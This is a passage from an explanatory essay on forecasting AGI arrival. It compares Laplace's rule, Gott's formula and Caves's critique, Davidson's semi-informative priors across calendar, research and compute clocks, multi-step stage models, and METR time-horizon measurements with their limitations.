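They call this the time-invariant Laplace's rule. It gives the same answer whether we measure in days or decades. The chance of AGI is 1/71, or 1.4%, in the next year and 10/80, or 12.5%, in the next ten years. The implied hazard rate is 1/*T*, which is the gamma result with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

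Sevilla and Erdil also try to derive the formula from a prior that has the same form in any unit of time. The only such prior gives each rate λ a weight proportional to 1/λ. It works well for events that have already happened, but for an event that has never happened, it puts so much weight on tiny rates that the chance of a first occurrence is zero. They fix this by adding one imaginary success to the record, which gives *t*/(*T* + *t*) again.

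Sevilla and Erdil warn that the imaginary success makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the wait so far has been short. One day after the start of the Dartmouth workshop, for example, the formula would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving the next day.

A forecast depends much less on such choices when the record contains real successes. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile over seven and a half years. Using the last three such earthquakes, the unit-free prior gives 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Using the fourteen since 1906, the unit-free prior gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%. The record for AGI contains no successes, so the forecast depends on the imaginary success.

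### Gott at the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different argument, which he published in *Nature* in 1993. He had thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the date of his visit, so it was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's lifetime and had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. In that case the Wall would last for at least another third of its present age and at most another three times its present age, which meant from two years and eight months to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

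In general, suppose that something has lasted for a time *T*. It will last for another *t* or more only if the part of its life already over is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*) of the whole. If every point in its life is equally likely to be the present, the chance of this is

chance of lasting another *t* = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

If the wait for AGI has lasted *T* so far, Gott's argument gives a chance of *t*/(*T* + *t*) that it ends within a further *t*, the same as the time-invariant rule. Gott usually states a 95% confidence range for the remaining time, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age. For AGI, that range puts arrival between about 2028 and 4756.

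Gott's formula is an example of the Lindy effect, which Ord studies. The effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians theorised about how long shows would run. In its strict form, the expected remaining life is proportional to the present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that the strict form requires the probability density of lifetimes to fall as an inverse power of the lifetime, with an exponent greater than 2. Gott's formula has an exponent of exactly 2, so the median remaining wait equals the wait so far, but the mean is infinite because a few possible waits are enormously long.

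### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks that Gott's argument proves much less than Gott claims. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) accepts that someone who comes across a process without knowing when it began should treat every point in its life as equally likely. But that person can't use Gott's formula, which requires the process's age, and someone who knows the age should no longer treat every point as equally likely. Gott knew that the Berlin Wall was eight years old, so Caves argues that he should have started with his prior beliefs about how long such walls last, ruled out lifetimes under eight years and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

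On this view, all the predictive power comes from the prior. Caves shows that Gott's formula follows only from a prior density proportional to 1/*T*², which is right for a process with no identifiable time scale. We know a time scale for most things. A thirty-minute timer that has run for twenty minutes has ten left, yet Gott's formula gives it a 50% chance of running for at least another twenty. An atom with a known decay rate is no more or less likely to decay because it has already lasted a long time. *Statistics for lazy people, part 1* uses the formula to conclude that a house that has gone ten years without a fire has only a 25% chance of reaching forty years without one, but an insurer's records would give a very different figure.

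Caves also shows how partial knowledge changes the forecast. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so Gott's formula gives it a 50% chance of publishing for at least another 123 years. If the journal instead has a constant hazard rate of one in sixty years, roughly a human lifetime, the chance is 13%. Caves then keeps the sixty-year scale but lets the hazard rate fall with age, assuming that past success makes further success more likely, and gets a chance of about 30%.

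In 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department to test Gott's confidence in his own predictions. Gott's formula gave each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. Caves took this to confirm that the rule fails once the age is known. In 2008, he reported in a second paper with the same main title that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

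The same paper discusses a prediction Gott made in 1996, with 95% confidence, that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win it again between 1999 and 5077. His formula gave them only a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If each of the thirty major-league clubs had been given an equal chance every year, the figure would have been 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One win can't show which figure was better, but anyone who knew the number of clubs had a reason to prefer 26%.

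### What Gott's defenders reply

Gott's defenders say he never meant the formula to override such knowledge. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland point out that he excluded an atom with a known rate of decay. Gott also wrote that data on the lifetimes of other intelligent species could give a better forecast for ours. Caves replies that Gott applied the formula to New York plays, governments and his own life, all of which have familiar time scales.

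Monton and Kierland defend a weaker claim, that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two shooting. The visitor learns from a sign that one has been shooting for a few minutes and the other for years. If both stopped within the next few minutes, the visitor would be much more surprised that the older one had stopped. The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that someone without data should get some before making predictions. Monton and Kierland answer that data may be hard to get, and that we can still make a reasonable guess in the meantime.

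Monton and Kierland also disagree with Caves about the prior. Gott defended a prior proportional to 1/*T*, and they think the best case for it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that it is the only prior that keeps predictions from depending on the date of the observation or the unit of time. Caves answers that a process we happen to find under way is likely to be one of the longer ones. Correcting for this changes the required prior to 1/*T*² but does not change the forecast.

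Both sides therefore agree that the formula works for someone who has no idea of the time scale, but not for someone who knows the process well. Whether it applies to AGI depends on which description fits AGI forecasters better.

### The argument against imminence

Suppose that AGI has a constant hazard rate, that we know nothing about that rate except what we can infer from the wait so far, and that seventy years of research have not produced AGI. Then the chance that AGI arrives within ten years is lower now than it was at the start of any earlier decade. Under the time-invariant rule, that chance would have been 50% in 1966 and 25% in 1986, and it is 12.5% now.

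The reasoning is valid, but it still leaves a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years, which is large enough for governments and companies to plan for. Its 1.4% chance for the next year is also close to some estimates from the opposite argument, such as the 2.4% for a methodical search that started with a 90% chance of success by 2056. The two arguments disagree much more about whether the chance is rising or falling than about how high it is now.

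The weakest premise is that we know nothing else about the rate. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will begin to transform the world. But someone can be very unsure of a date and still know something about the time scale. A doctor can't say when a healthy fifty-year-old will die, but knows it will happen in less than 150 years.

Other technologies are one possible source of such knowledge. Issawiki expresses some doubt about Davidson's case against Laplace's rule, and compares the problem to guessing how long a building will stand. We should use what we know about other buildings, but someone who had never seen one could reasonably base a guess on its age alone. If past inventions resemble AGI closely enough to show how long ambitious research usually takes, their record should replace the uniform prior. Otherwise, the time already spent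 waiting is nearly all the evidence we have.

The forecast also depends on when the search really began. A forecaster who is confident that nobody could have built AGI before 2010 counts only the sixteen years of failure since then. The time-invariant rule then gives a probability of 10/26, or 38%, for the next ten years, three times the figure for a search that began in 1956. Excluding the earlier failures raises the probability because they were the main evidence that the rate is low.

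Caves observes that what we learn by watching a process is usually a better guide to its future than its age combined with a prior. To predict how long a play will run, for example, we could look at its attendance and balance sheet. Evidence about what current AI systems can do, what they still lack and how quickly researchers are closing the gap may likewise be a better guide to when artificial general intelligence will arrive than the time already spent waiting combined with a prior.

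Such evidence could also show that the hazard rate is not constant, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that improving technology presumably makes AGI more likely over time. The variance identity can be used to calculate how much improvement would reverse the argument. After seventy years, the time-invariant rule gives an average hazard rate of 1/70 and a variance of 1/70². If the hazard rate had been constant until now but began to grow by a fixed percentage each year, the estimated chance of AGI arriving soon would rise if that growth exceeded 1/70, or about 1.4%, a year.

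## Counting years, researchers or computing power

The argument against imminence counts failures in calendar years, but AI researchers together do far more work in a year now than in 1956. If work brings AGI closer, it might be better to count researcher-years (one researcher working for one year) or computing power ("compute"). Changing the unit can turn a falling yearly chance of AGI into a steady or rising one. The most developed model comparing these units is in Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on the risks of advanced AI.

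### From effort to years

To convert a hazard rate from one clock to another, multiply it by the speed of the new clock:

hazard per year = hazard per unit of input × input added per year

If the baggage belt starts to run twice as fast, the chance that the next bag is the passenger's stays the same, but the chance that the passenger's bag comes out in the next minute roughly doubles.

Davidson cites a count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019, and supposes that there were ten AI researchers in 1956. If each researcher-year has a one in ten million chance of producing AGI, regardless of how much research came before, then the chance of AGI was one in a million in 1956 and about 0.2% in 2019. The hazard per calendar year grew by 13% a year because the number of researchers did, even though the hazard per researcher-year was constant.

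Measured in researcher-years, the wait also looks much more recent. At 13% annual growth, the total doubles about every six years, so about half of all AI research was done in the last six years.

Counting researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years removes the fall in the yearly chance of AGI that the argument against imminence relies on, provided the total grows steadily. After *X* units without AGI, the time-invariant Laplace's rule gives a hazard rate of 1/*X* per unit. Multiplying this by the units added per year gives a yearly hazard rate equal to the growth rate of the total, which is constant if growth is steady. With 13% growth a year, a forecaster who counts researcher-years would give AGI an 11.5% chance of arriving within a year and a 71% chance within ten, and would have given the same chances in 1976 and 1996.

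### Testing the compute clock

A simple test, not in Davidson's report, shows what is wrong with such forecasts. Suppose that the total compute ever used for AI grows fivefold a year. That rate is not extreme, since Davidson reports that spending on the largest training runs, the computations that produce AI models, grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, and compute was also getting cheaper.

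Gott's formula gives a chance of *X*/5*X*, or 1/5, that AGI will still not have arrived when the total has grown from *X* to 5*X*, and therefore an 80% chance that it will arrive within the year. This is high because the coming year will use four times as much compute as all previous years together, so most of the search always seems to lie ahead.

A forecaster who had used this method through ten years of such growth would have given AGI an 80% chance of arriving each year and been wrong every time. Under the formula, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million, yet the forecast for the eleventh year would still be 80%. Davidson raises the same objection to treating each researcher-year as a trial. He notes that even after a million years of exponentially growing effort without AGI, the forecast for the next year would be just as confident.

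Starting with more doubt only delays the problem. Suppose that a forecaster puts the chance that AGI needs more than *x* units of compute at *N*/(*N* + *x*), which makes *N* the median estimate. Then 82% of the probability lies between a tenth of *N* and ten times *N*. If total compute grows fivefold a year, it crosses that range in less than three years. The forecaster would have to be 82% sure that AGI will arrive in one particular three-year period. If that period passed without AGI, the forecaster would soon be back to giving it a nearly 80% chance of arriving each year.

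Davidson avoids this by counting each 1% increase in the total as one trial. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 is one trial, and so is going from 10,000 to 10,100. A fivefold increase contains about 162 trials whatever the starting amount. Steady growth therefore produces the same number of trials every year, which makes counting trials equivalent to counting years. After ten years of fivefold growth, the time-invariant rule gives 1/11, or 9%, for the eleventh year, and each further year without success lowers that figure.

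The percentage clock has an awkward implication of its own. It makes AGI as likely to arrive while a handful of pioneers double their total effort as while tens of thousands of researchers double theirs. Davidson's justification is a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers, and δ and φ constants:

rate of improvement in *A* = δ*LA*^φ

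If φ is below 1, dividing both sides by *A*^φ and adding up over time shows that *A*^(1−φ) is proportional to the total number of researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in that total therefore improves the technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. If every 1% improvement in the technology is equally likely to produce AGI, then every 1% increase in total researcher-years is also as likely as any other to produce it.

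The evidence that φ is below 1 is fairly good. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, but technology did not improve at an ever faster rate. The assumption that each 1% improvement has the same chance of producing AGI rests more on judgement. Davidson says only that, to him, impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1%.

### Davidson's model

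Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much time, research and compute had gone into AI, and that AGI had not yet arrived. He asks what chance of AGI that person should have assigned in 2021. By AGI he means one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Like Laplace, he treats the search as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success *p*. But he doesn't assume that every value of *p* was equally likely at the start. Instead he uses a beta distribution, which gives each value a weight proportional to

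*p*^(*v*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*u*−1)

Here *v* is a number of virtual successes and *u* a number of virtual failures. They are imaginary results that represent the forecaster's starting belief, and Laplace's rule has one of each. The chance that the first trial succeeds is *v*/(*v* + *u*). Write this first-trial probability as 1/*N*. Every real failure adds one to *u*, so after *n* failures

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

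To picture the whole forecast, draw a value of *p* at random from the beta distribution, run trials with that chance until one succeeds, and write down how many it took. Over many repetitions, the numbers follow a beta-geometric distribution. With one virtual success, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within the first *N* − 1 trials, and after *n* failures

chance of success within the next *m* trials = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

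The calculation can treat each calendar year as a trial, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success. After seventy years of failure since 1956, these assumptions give AGI a 1/370 chance (0.27%) of arriving in the next year and a 10/379 chance (about 2.6%) of arriving in the next ten years. Laplace's rule gives 12.3% for the same ten years.

Davidson rejects Laplace's rule because it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. Under that rule, past failure is the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year. But people in 1956 already had reason to doubt an early success, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Even as of 2020, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 4.2%.

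Years of failure reduce the estimated chance of AGI less when the first-trial probability is low. Seventy failures cut Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72, but they cut a chance of 1/300 by only a fifth, and a chance of 1/1,000 by only 7%. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries has learned little from its absence after seventy years. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is a good reason not to be confident that AGI will arrive very soon, but a poor reason to dismiss the possibility. He argues that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

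The first-trial probability also affects the passenger's other worry, that the bag was never on the plane, which corresponds to AGI being impossible. If someone in 1956 gave that a 20% chance, the failures up to 2020 would have raised it to only 23% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 67% with one of 1/10. Davidson finds the rise to 67% implausibly large and treats it as a reason to reject such high first-trial probabilities.

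The number of virtual successes, which corresponds to the parameter *a* in the gamma distribution, determines how quickly failures lower the forecast. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/1,100 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/200 with one, and to 1/110 with ten. If the true chance were 1/100, a hundred failures in a row would happen 37% of the time. That is only mildly surprising, so Davidson thinks the drop to 1/1,100 is far too large and the drop to 1/110 too small. He prefers values between a half and one. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, half a virtual success gives a 3.6% chance of AGI by 2036, and one gives 4.2%.

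The last input is the start date. Under the time-invariant rule, starting the count in 2010 instead of 1956 tripled the chance of AGI within ten years. The date makes much less difference in Davidson's model, because the early failures that a later start excludes had little influence. Starting in 2000, about when $1 billion could first buy machines with roughly the computing power of a human brain, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

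People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would lower the chance to 0.2%, but technology changed very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the millennia before 1956 amount to only 139 modern years, and the chance by 2036 is 3.1%.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

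The first-trial probability affects the result most. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble the search for AGI in some way.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 |
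| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | The forecasts for all of them together must be believable | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle about one in 170 open conjectures a year | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, because a serious scientific field is trying to build AGI and most experts think it feasible. But his eleven examples are all successes, so they leave out the projects that are still failing. He tries to correct for this with a cautious estimate of 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a hundred years of the start of research.

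The second class works as a check. If every ambitious project under way in 2020 had a first-trial probability of 1/50, the method would predict many world-changing inventions that nobody expects. His best data, from the research group AI Impacts, were on mathematical conjectures, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

Davidson settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says someone else could reasonably arrive at numbers three times higher or lower.

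### Results on the three clocks

Davidson wants a field that grows at a typical rate to get the same forecast whether he counts researcher-years or calendar years. He takes 4.3% a year as typical, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing at about that rate for twenty years.

A total that grows by 11% a year goes through as many 1% increases in one year as a total that grows by 4.3% a year does in two and a half years. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half years of ordinary research. The 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 count as 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 years count as 40. With *N* at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about twice the figure from counting calendar years.

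For the compute clock, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson bases a rough conversion between compute and research on an OpenAI study. The study found that over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings. He estimates that total researcher-years doubled about once in that time, so he treats one doubling of researcher-years as worth about five doublings of compute.

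When measuring by compute, he starts counting from the amount that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by a factor of about a hundred billion, and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million on compute to train its language model GPT-3. He assumes that the price will fall by another factor of a hundred by 2036, and that the most expensive training run by then will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the lower spending and 13% with the higher.

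Davidson also tries basing the first-trial probability on biology. In one version, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first thirty years. In another, the 50% point is the far larger amount of computation done by all the nervous systems that evolution needed to produce humans. The evolutionary version also assumes that AGI could not arrive until a training run used as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks. GPT-3 used only about 300 times that much, so the calculation ignores nearly all the earlier failures, as a traveler would ignore the minutes before the luggage belt starts moving. Including the biological versions raises his central estimate on the compute clock to 15%.

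The table below gives Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 under each way of counting. The last column combines high inputs with a start date of around 2000 or, for computing power, the two-week threshold.

| Clock | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

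The late start matters more for researcher-years than for calendar years, because faster growth means more failures fall in the decades that the late start excludes.

For an overall forecast, Davidson starts with a weight of 30% on each clock and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updates the weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020, which reduces the share of versions that gave AGI a higher chance of arriving by then. For instance, if a forecaster splits the weight equally between the central calendar version and a very optimistic compute version, the update lowers the compute version's share from 50% to 23%. The combined forecast for 2036 is then 8.3%, compared with 13% if the weights were fixed.

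The overall estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Epoch AI gives about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050, based on the same distribution.

For 2100, Davidson gives only an overall forecast. Applying his central assumptions to each clock separately, without the biological versions, gives a probability of AGI by 2100 of about 18% on the calendar clock and 21% on each of the others. The results differ much less for 2100 than for 2036 because he assumes that the number of researchers grows at the ordinary 4.3% after 2036, and that spending on the largest training run stops growing.

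### Objections

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, calls the first-trial probability useless. The commenter argues that research has no clear-cut first trial, so it makes no sense to assign a probability to one, let alone relate that probability to the success of all later trials.

Davidson agrees that AI research is not literally a series of trials with a fixed chance of success. He says that readers can ignore the trials and treat the beta-geometric distribution as a direct statement of how much time, research or compute AGI might need. One can then set the first-trial probability by asking how likely AGI was to arrive within a hundred years of the start of research. An answer of 25% corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Davidson also uses much smaller trials in his calculations than the ones he describes,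 and finds that dividing them further does not change the results.

This deals with the complaint that no particular piece of research was the first trial. It doesn't show that 25% was a better answer in 1956 than 5% or 60%, a choice Davidson supports only with the reference classes. His reviewers suggested several others, including hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality, and the time it takes to realise a technology after it is first conceived, as with the computer from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Epoch AI says that the choice of classes greatly affects the result.

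Davidson concedes that the choice is subjective, but argues that several weak comparisons can together narrow the range of reasonable values. Even so, across the range he considers reasonable, 1/1,000 to 1/100, the calendar forecast for 2036 varies from 1.5% to 9%. Laplace's rule doesn't use reference classes, but it also assumes a first-trial probability, and its value of 1/2 is far higher than any of the four classes suggests.

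A related worry is that the method would make absurd events look likely, such as discovering the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs for the stone would be different. No serious scientific field is looking for it, people began trying to turn lead into gold long ago, and there is much more reason to think the stone is impossible than to think AGI is, because the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist.

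AGI may be a matter of degree, which the LessWrong commenter mentions only as a quibble, but this causes real difficulty for a model in which every trial either succeeds or fails. If AI systems become more general gradually, two people can disagree about whether to record a given year as a failure. Davidson admits that a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI would probably leave his inputs unchanged, although it ought to change the forecast. A very different goal, such as a program that plays chess like a grandmaster, would belong to different reference classes, but this doesn't help people who disagree about whether a particular system already counts as AGI.

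### The model since 2020

The model's inputs date from 2020, but Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Most of that fall comes from the shorter time remaining rather than from greater pessimism. In the version that counts calendar years, the chance drops from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because eleven years remain instead of sixteen.

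The 4.6% still relies on Davidson's 2020 assumptions about how fast research and compute would grow. Faster growth lowers the forecast by adding to the failures so far, but raises it by adding to the trials still to come. The next table applies his formula to the ten years from 2026, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, but the calculations are not his. The compute rows are based on the assumption that the largest training run is now a thousand times the size of GPT-3's, and on his exchange rate, under which each tenfold increase in compute counts as about eleven ordinary years.

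| Clock and growth | Ordinary years of failure so far | Ordinary years in the next ten | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 174 | 25 | 5.0% |
| Researcher-years, growing 21% a year | 317 | 45 | 6.9% |
| Compute, growing a thousandfold in ten years | 226 | 33 | 5.9% |
| Compute, growing fivefold a year | 226 | 76 | 12.7% |

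Raising the assumed growth rate of research from 11% to 21% increases the forecast by much less than 50%, because the higher rate also applies to the past. If growth has been steady since 1956 and stays steady, the next ten years contain one seventh as many trials as the past seventy, whatever the growth rate. The forecast therefore cannot exceed 10/80, or 12.5%, which is what the time-invariant rule gives when time is measured in calendar years.

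The forecast can exceed that limit only if growth is faster than the past average, as in the last row of the table. But fivefold growth a year for ten years would make the largest training run nearly ten million times its current size, so the forecast depends on whether anyone could pay for that much compute and supply the chips and electricity.

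## Breakthroughs that need several steps, and visible progress

Laplace's rule and Davidson's model treat each year, or each increase in research or compute, as one attempt at the whole of AGI. But AGI may need several breakthroughs, each building on the last. If so, a long wait can make AGI more likely in the coming year, even if there is no date by which it must arrive, because the early breakthroughs have had time to happen.

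### The stage model

A stage model describes an event that needs several successive steps, each with its own waiting time. The simplest version has two steps with the same constant hazard λ, and the second cannot start until the first is complete.

The chance that neither step is complete by time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). For exactly one to be complete, the first must happen at some moment *s*, and the second must not happen in the remaining *t* − *s*. The density for this is λe^(−λ*s*) × e^(−λ(*t*−*s*)), which equals λe^(−λ*t*) whatever *s* is. Adding up over every moment from 0 to *t* gives λ*t*e^(−λ*t*). AGI has not arrived in either case, so the survival probability is the sum of the two:

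*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)(1 + λ*t*)

AGI can arrive in the next instant only if exactly one step is complete, and it then arrives at the rate λ. Given that AGI has not arrived, the chance of being in that position is λ*t*/(1 + λ*t*). Hence

*h*(*t*) = λ²*t* / (1 + λ*t*)

The hazard rate starts at zero and rises towards λ without reaching it. If each step takes twenty years on average, λ is 5% a year. After twenty years without AGI, the first step has a 50% chance of being complete, and the hazard rate is 2.5% a year.

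With *k* steps, the total wait has an Erlang distribution, which takes its name from Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone traffic. The chance that exactly *j* steps are complete is proportional to (λ*t*)^*j*/*j*!, and the hazard rate is λ multiplied by the chance that only the last step remains:

*h*(*t*) = λ × [(λ*t*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!] / [1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)²/2! + … + (λ*t*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

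The table gives the hazard rate per year when each step takes twenty years on average.

| Years waited | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.08% |
| 40 | 5% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 70 | 5% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

If AGI needs five such steps, a forecaster in 1956 could safely have ignored the chance of AGI arriving within a year. Seventy years later, the chance is more than 1% a year and still rising.

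### When the steps are unknown

The rise in the hazard rate depends on knowing how many steps there are and how fast they come. Suppose a forecaster knows that each step takes twenty years on average, but thinks AGI is equally likely to need one, two or five of them. The chance that AGI hasn't arrived after seventy years is 3% if it needs one step, 14% if it needs two and 73% if it needs five, so a wait that long is evidence that it needs five. The forecaster's overall hazard rate starts at 1.7% a year and stays between 1.7% and 1.8% over the seventy years. The two-step and five-step rates both rise, but the forecaster increasingly suspects that AGI needs five steps, which cancels the effect.

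Doubt about the rate can turn the rise into a fall. Take two steps, and describe the uncertainty about λ with the earlier gamma distribution that averages 5% a year (*a* = 1, *b* = 20). Averaging the two-step density and survival probability over that distribution, and dividing one by the other, gives

*h̄*(*t*) = 2*t* / ((20 + *t*)(20 + 2*t*))

The hazard rate rises to 1.7% a year after about fourteen years, then falls to 1.0% by year seventy, almost the same as the 1.1% for a single step.

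### Learning that a step is complete

All these estimates use only the time elapsed, but a traveller at the carousel can also look at the belt. Bags tagged with the traveller's own flight number show that the crew has opened the hold and started unloading, which the traveller couldn't learn from the elapsed time alone. Bags from another flight don't help, since they would be there whether or not the crew had started on the traveller's plane.

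In the stage model, if λ is known and *m* steps are complete, the hazard rate is

λ × (chance that AGI needs exactly *m* + 1 steps, given that *m* are complete and AGI has not arrived)

Twenty years into the two-step project, with λ at 5%, a forecaster who knows only how long the project has run puts the hazard rate at 2.5%. Learning that the first step is complete doubles this to 5%, and learning that it isn't reduces it to zero.

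The change is larger if the forecaster is also unsure of λ. With the gamma distribution and seventy years of waiting, learning that one of the two steps is complete raises the estimate from 1.0% to 2/90, or 2.2%. The estimate rises because only one step remains and because the completed step is evidence that steps get completed at a reasonable rate.

But progress can also make an early arrival less likely. The forecaster who thought AGI might need one, two or five steps has a hazard rate of 1.8% after seventy years. If they see that exactly one step is complete, they can rule out the one-step project, and the rate rises to 2.5%. If a second step is complete without producing AGI, the project must need five. The rate then drops to zero for the moment, because two more steps must come before the final one. People who thought that a machine able to hold a conversation would be an AGI are in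 a similar position if they now talk to one and decide that something is still missing.

### The case from measured progress

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often an AI model succeeds at each. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

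*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. It was 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

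METR originally estimated that horizons double every seven months. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the online post *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at tenfold a year. Its author expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, but still thinks the current rate suggests a median of three years until AGI.

If longer tasks need planning, memory and error correction that shorter ones don't, each increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is a visible sign that researchers have achieved part of what AGI requires. In the luggage analogy, this would be like seeing bags from the traveller's own flight arrive on the belt.

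The measurements have become less precise as the models have improved. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The historical record is also limited. When METR (2026) revised its task set, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, though most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals. METR also doesn't measure every model, according to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

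A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that people rely on. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the tasks cover software rather than general intelligence, and suspects that much of the recent gain came from giving models tools such as code interpreters. The role of tools matters less for forecasting AGI of any design, since a language model combined with tools could still be an AGI.

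METR lists ways in which its tasks are easier than real work, and Witkin quotes several of them in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

Data from AI companies suggest a large gap between AI's results on benchmarks and on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on research tasks their own staff gave to AI. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on standard benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

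A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If performance on real tasks improved as fast as on benchmark tasks, the gap would delay any given horizon by about three years at the old pace, or eighteen months at tenfold growth a year. Naam's more serious claim is that performance on real tasks improves more slowly, because OpenAI's horizon on them grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends predict.

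The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Naam reports that a rise of about five points has accompanied a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. That rule can be used to estimate horizons for models METR has not tested, but it is based on the models METR has tested and may not hold for others. Since the index consists of benchmark results, it also can't show whether benchmarks leave out something AGI needs.

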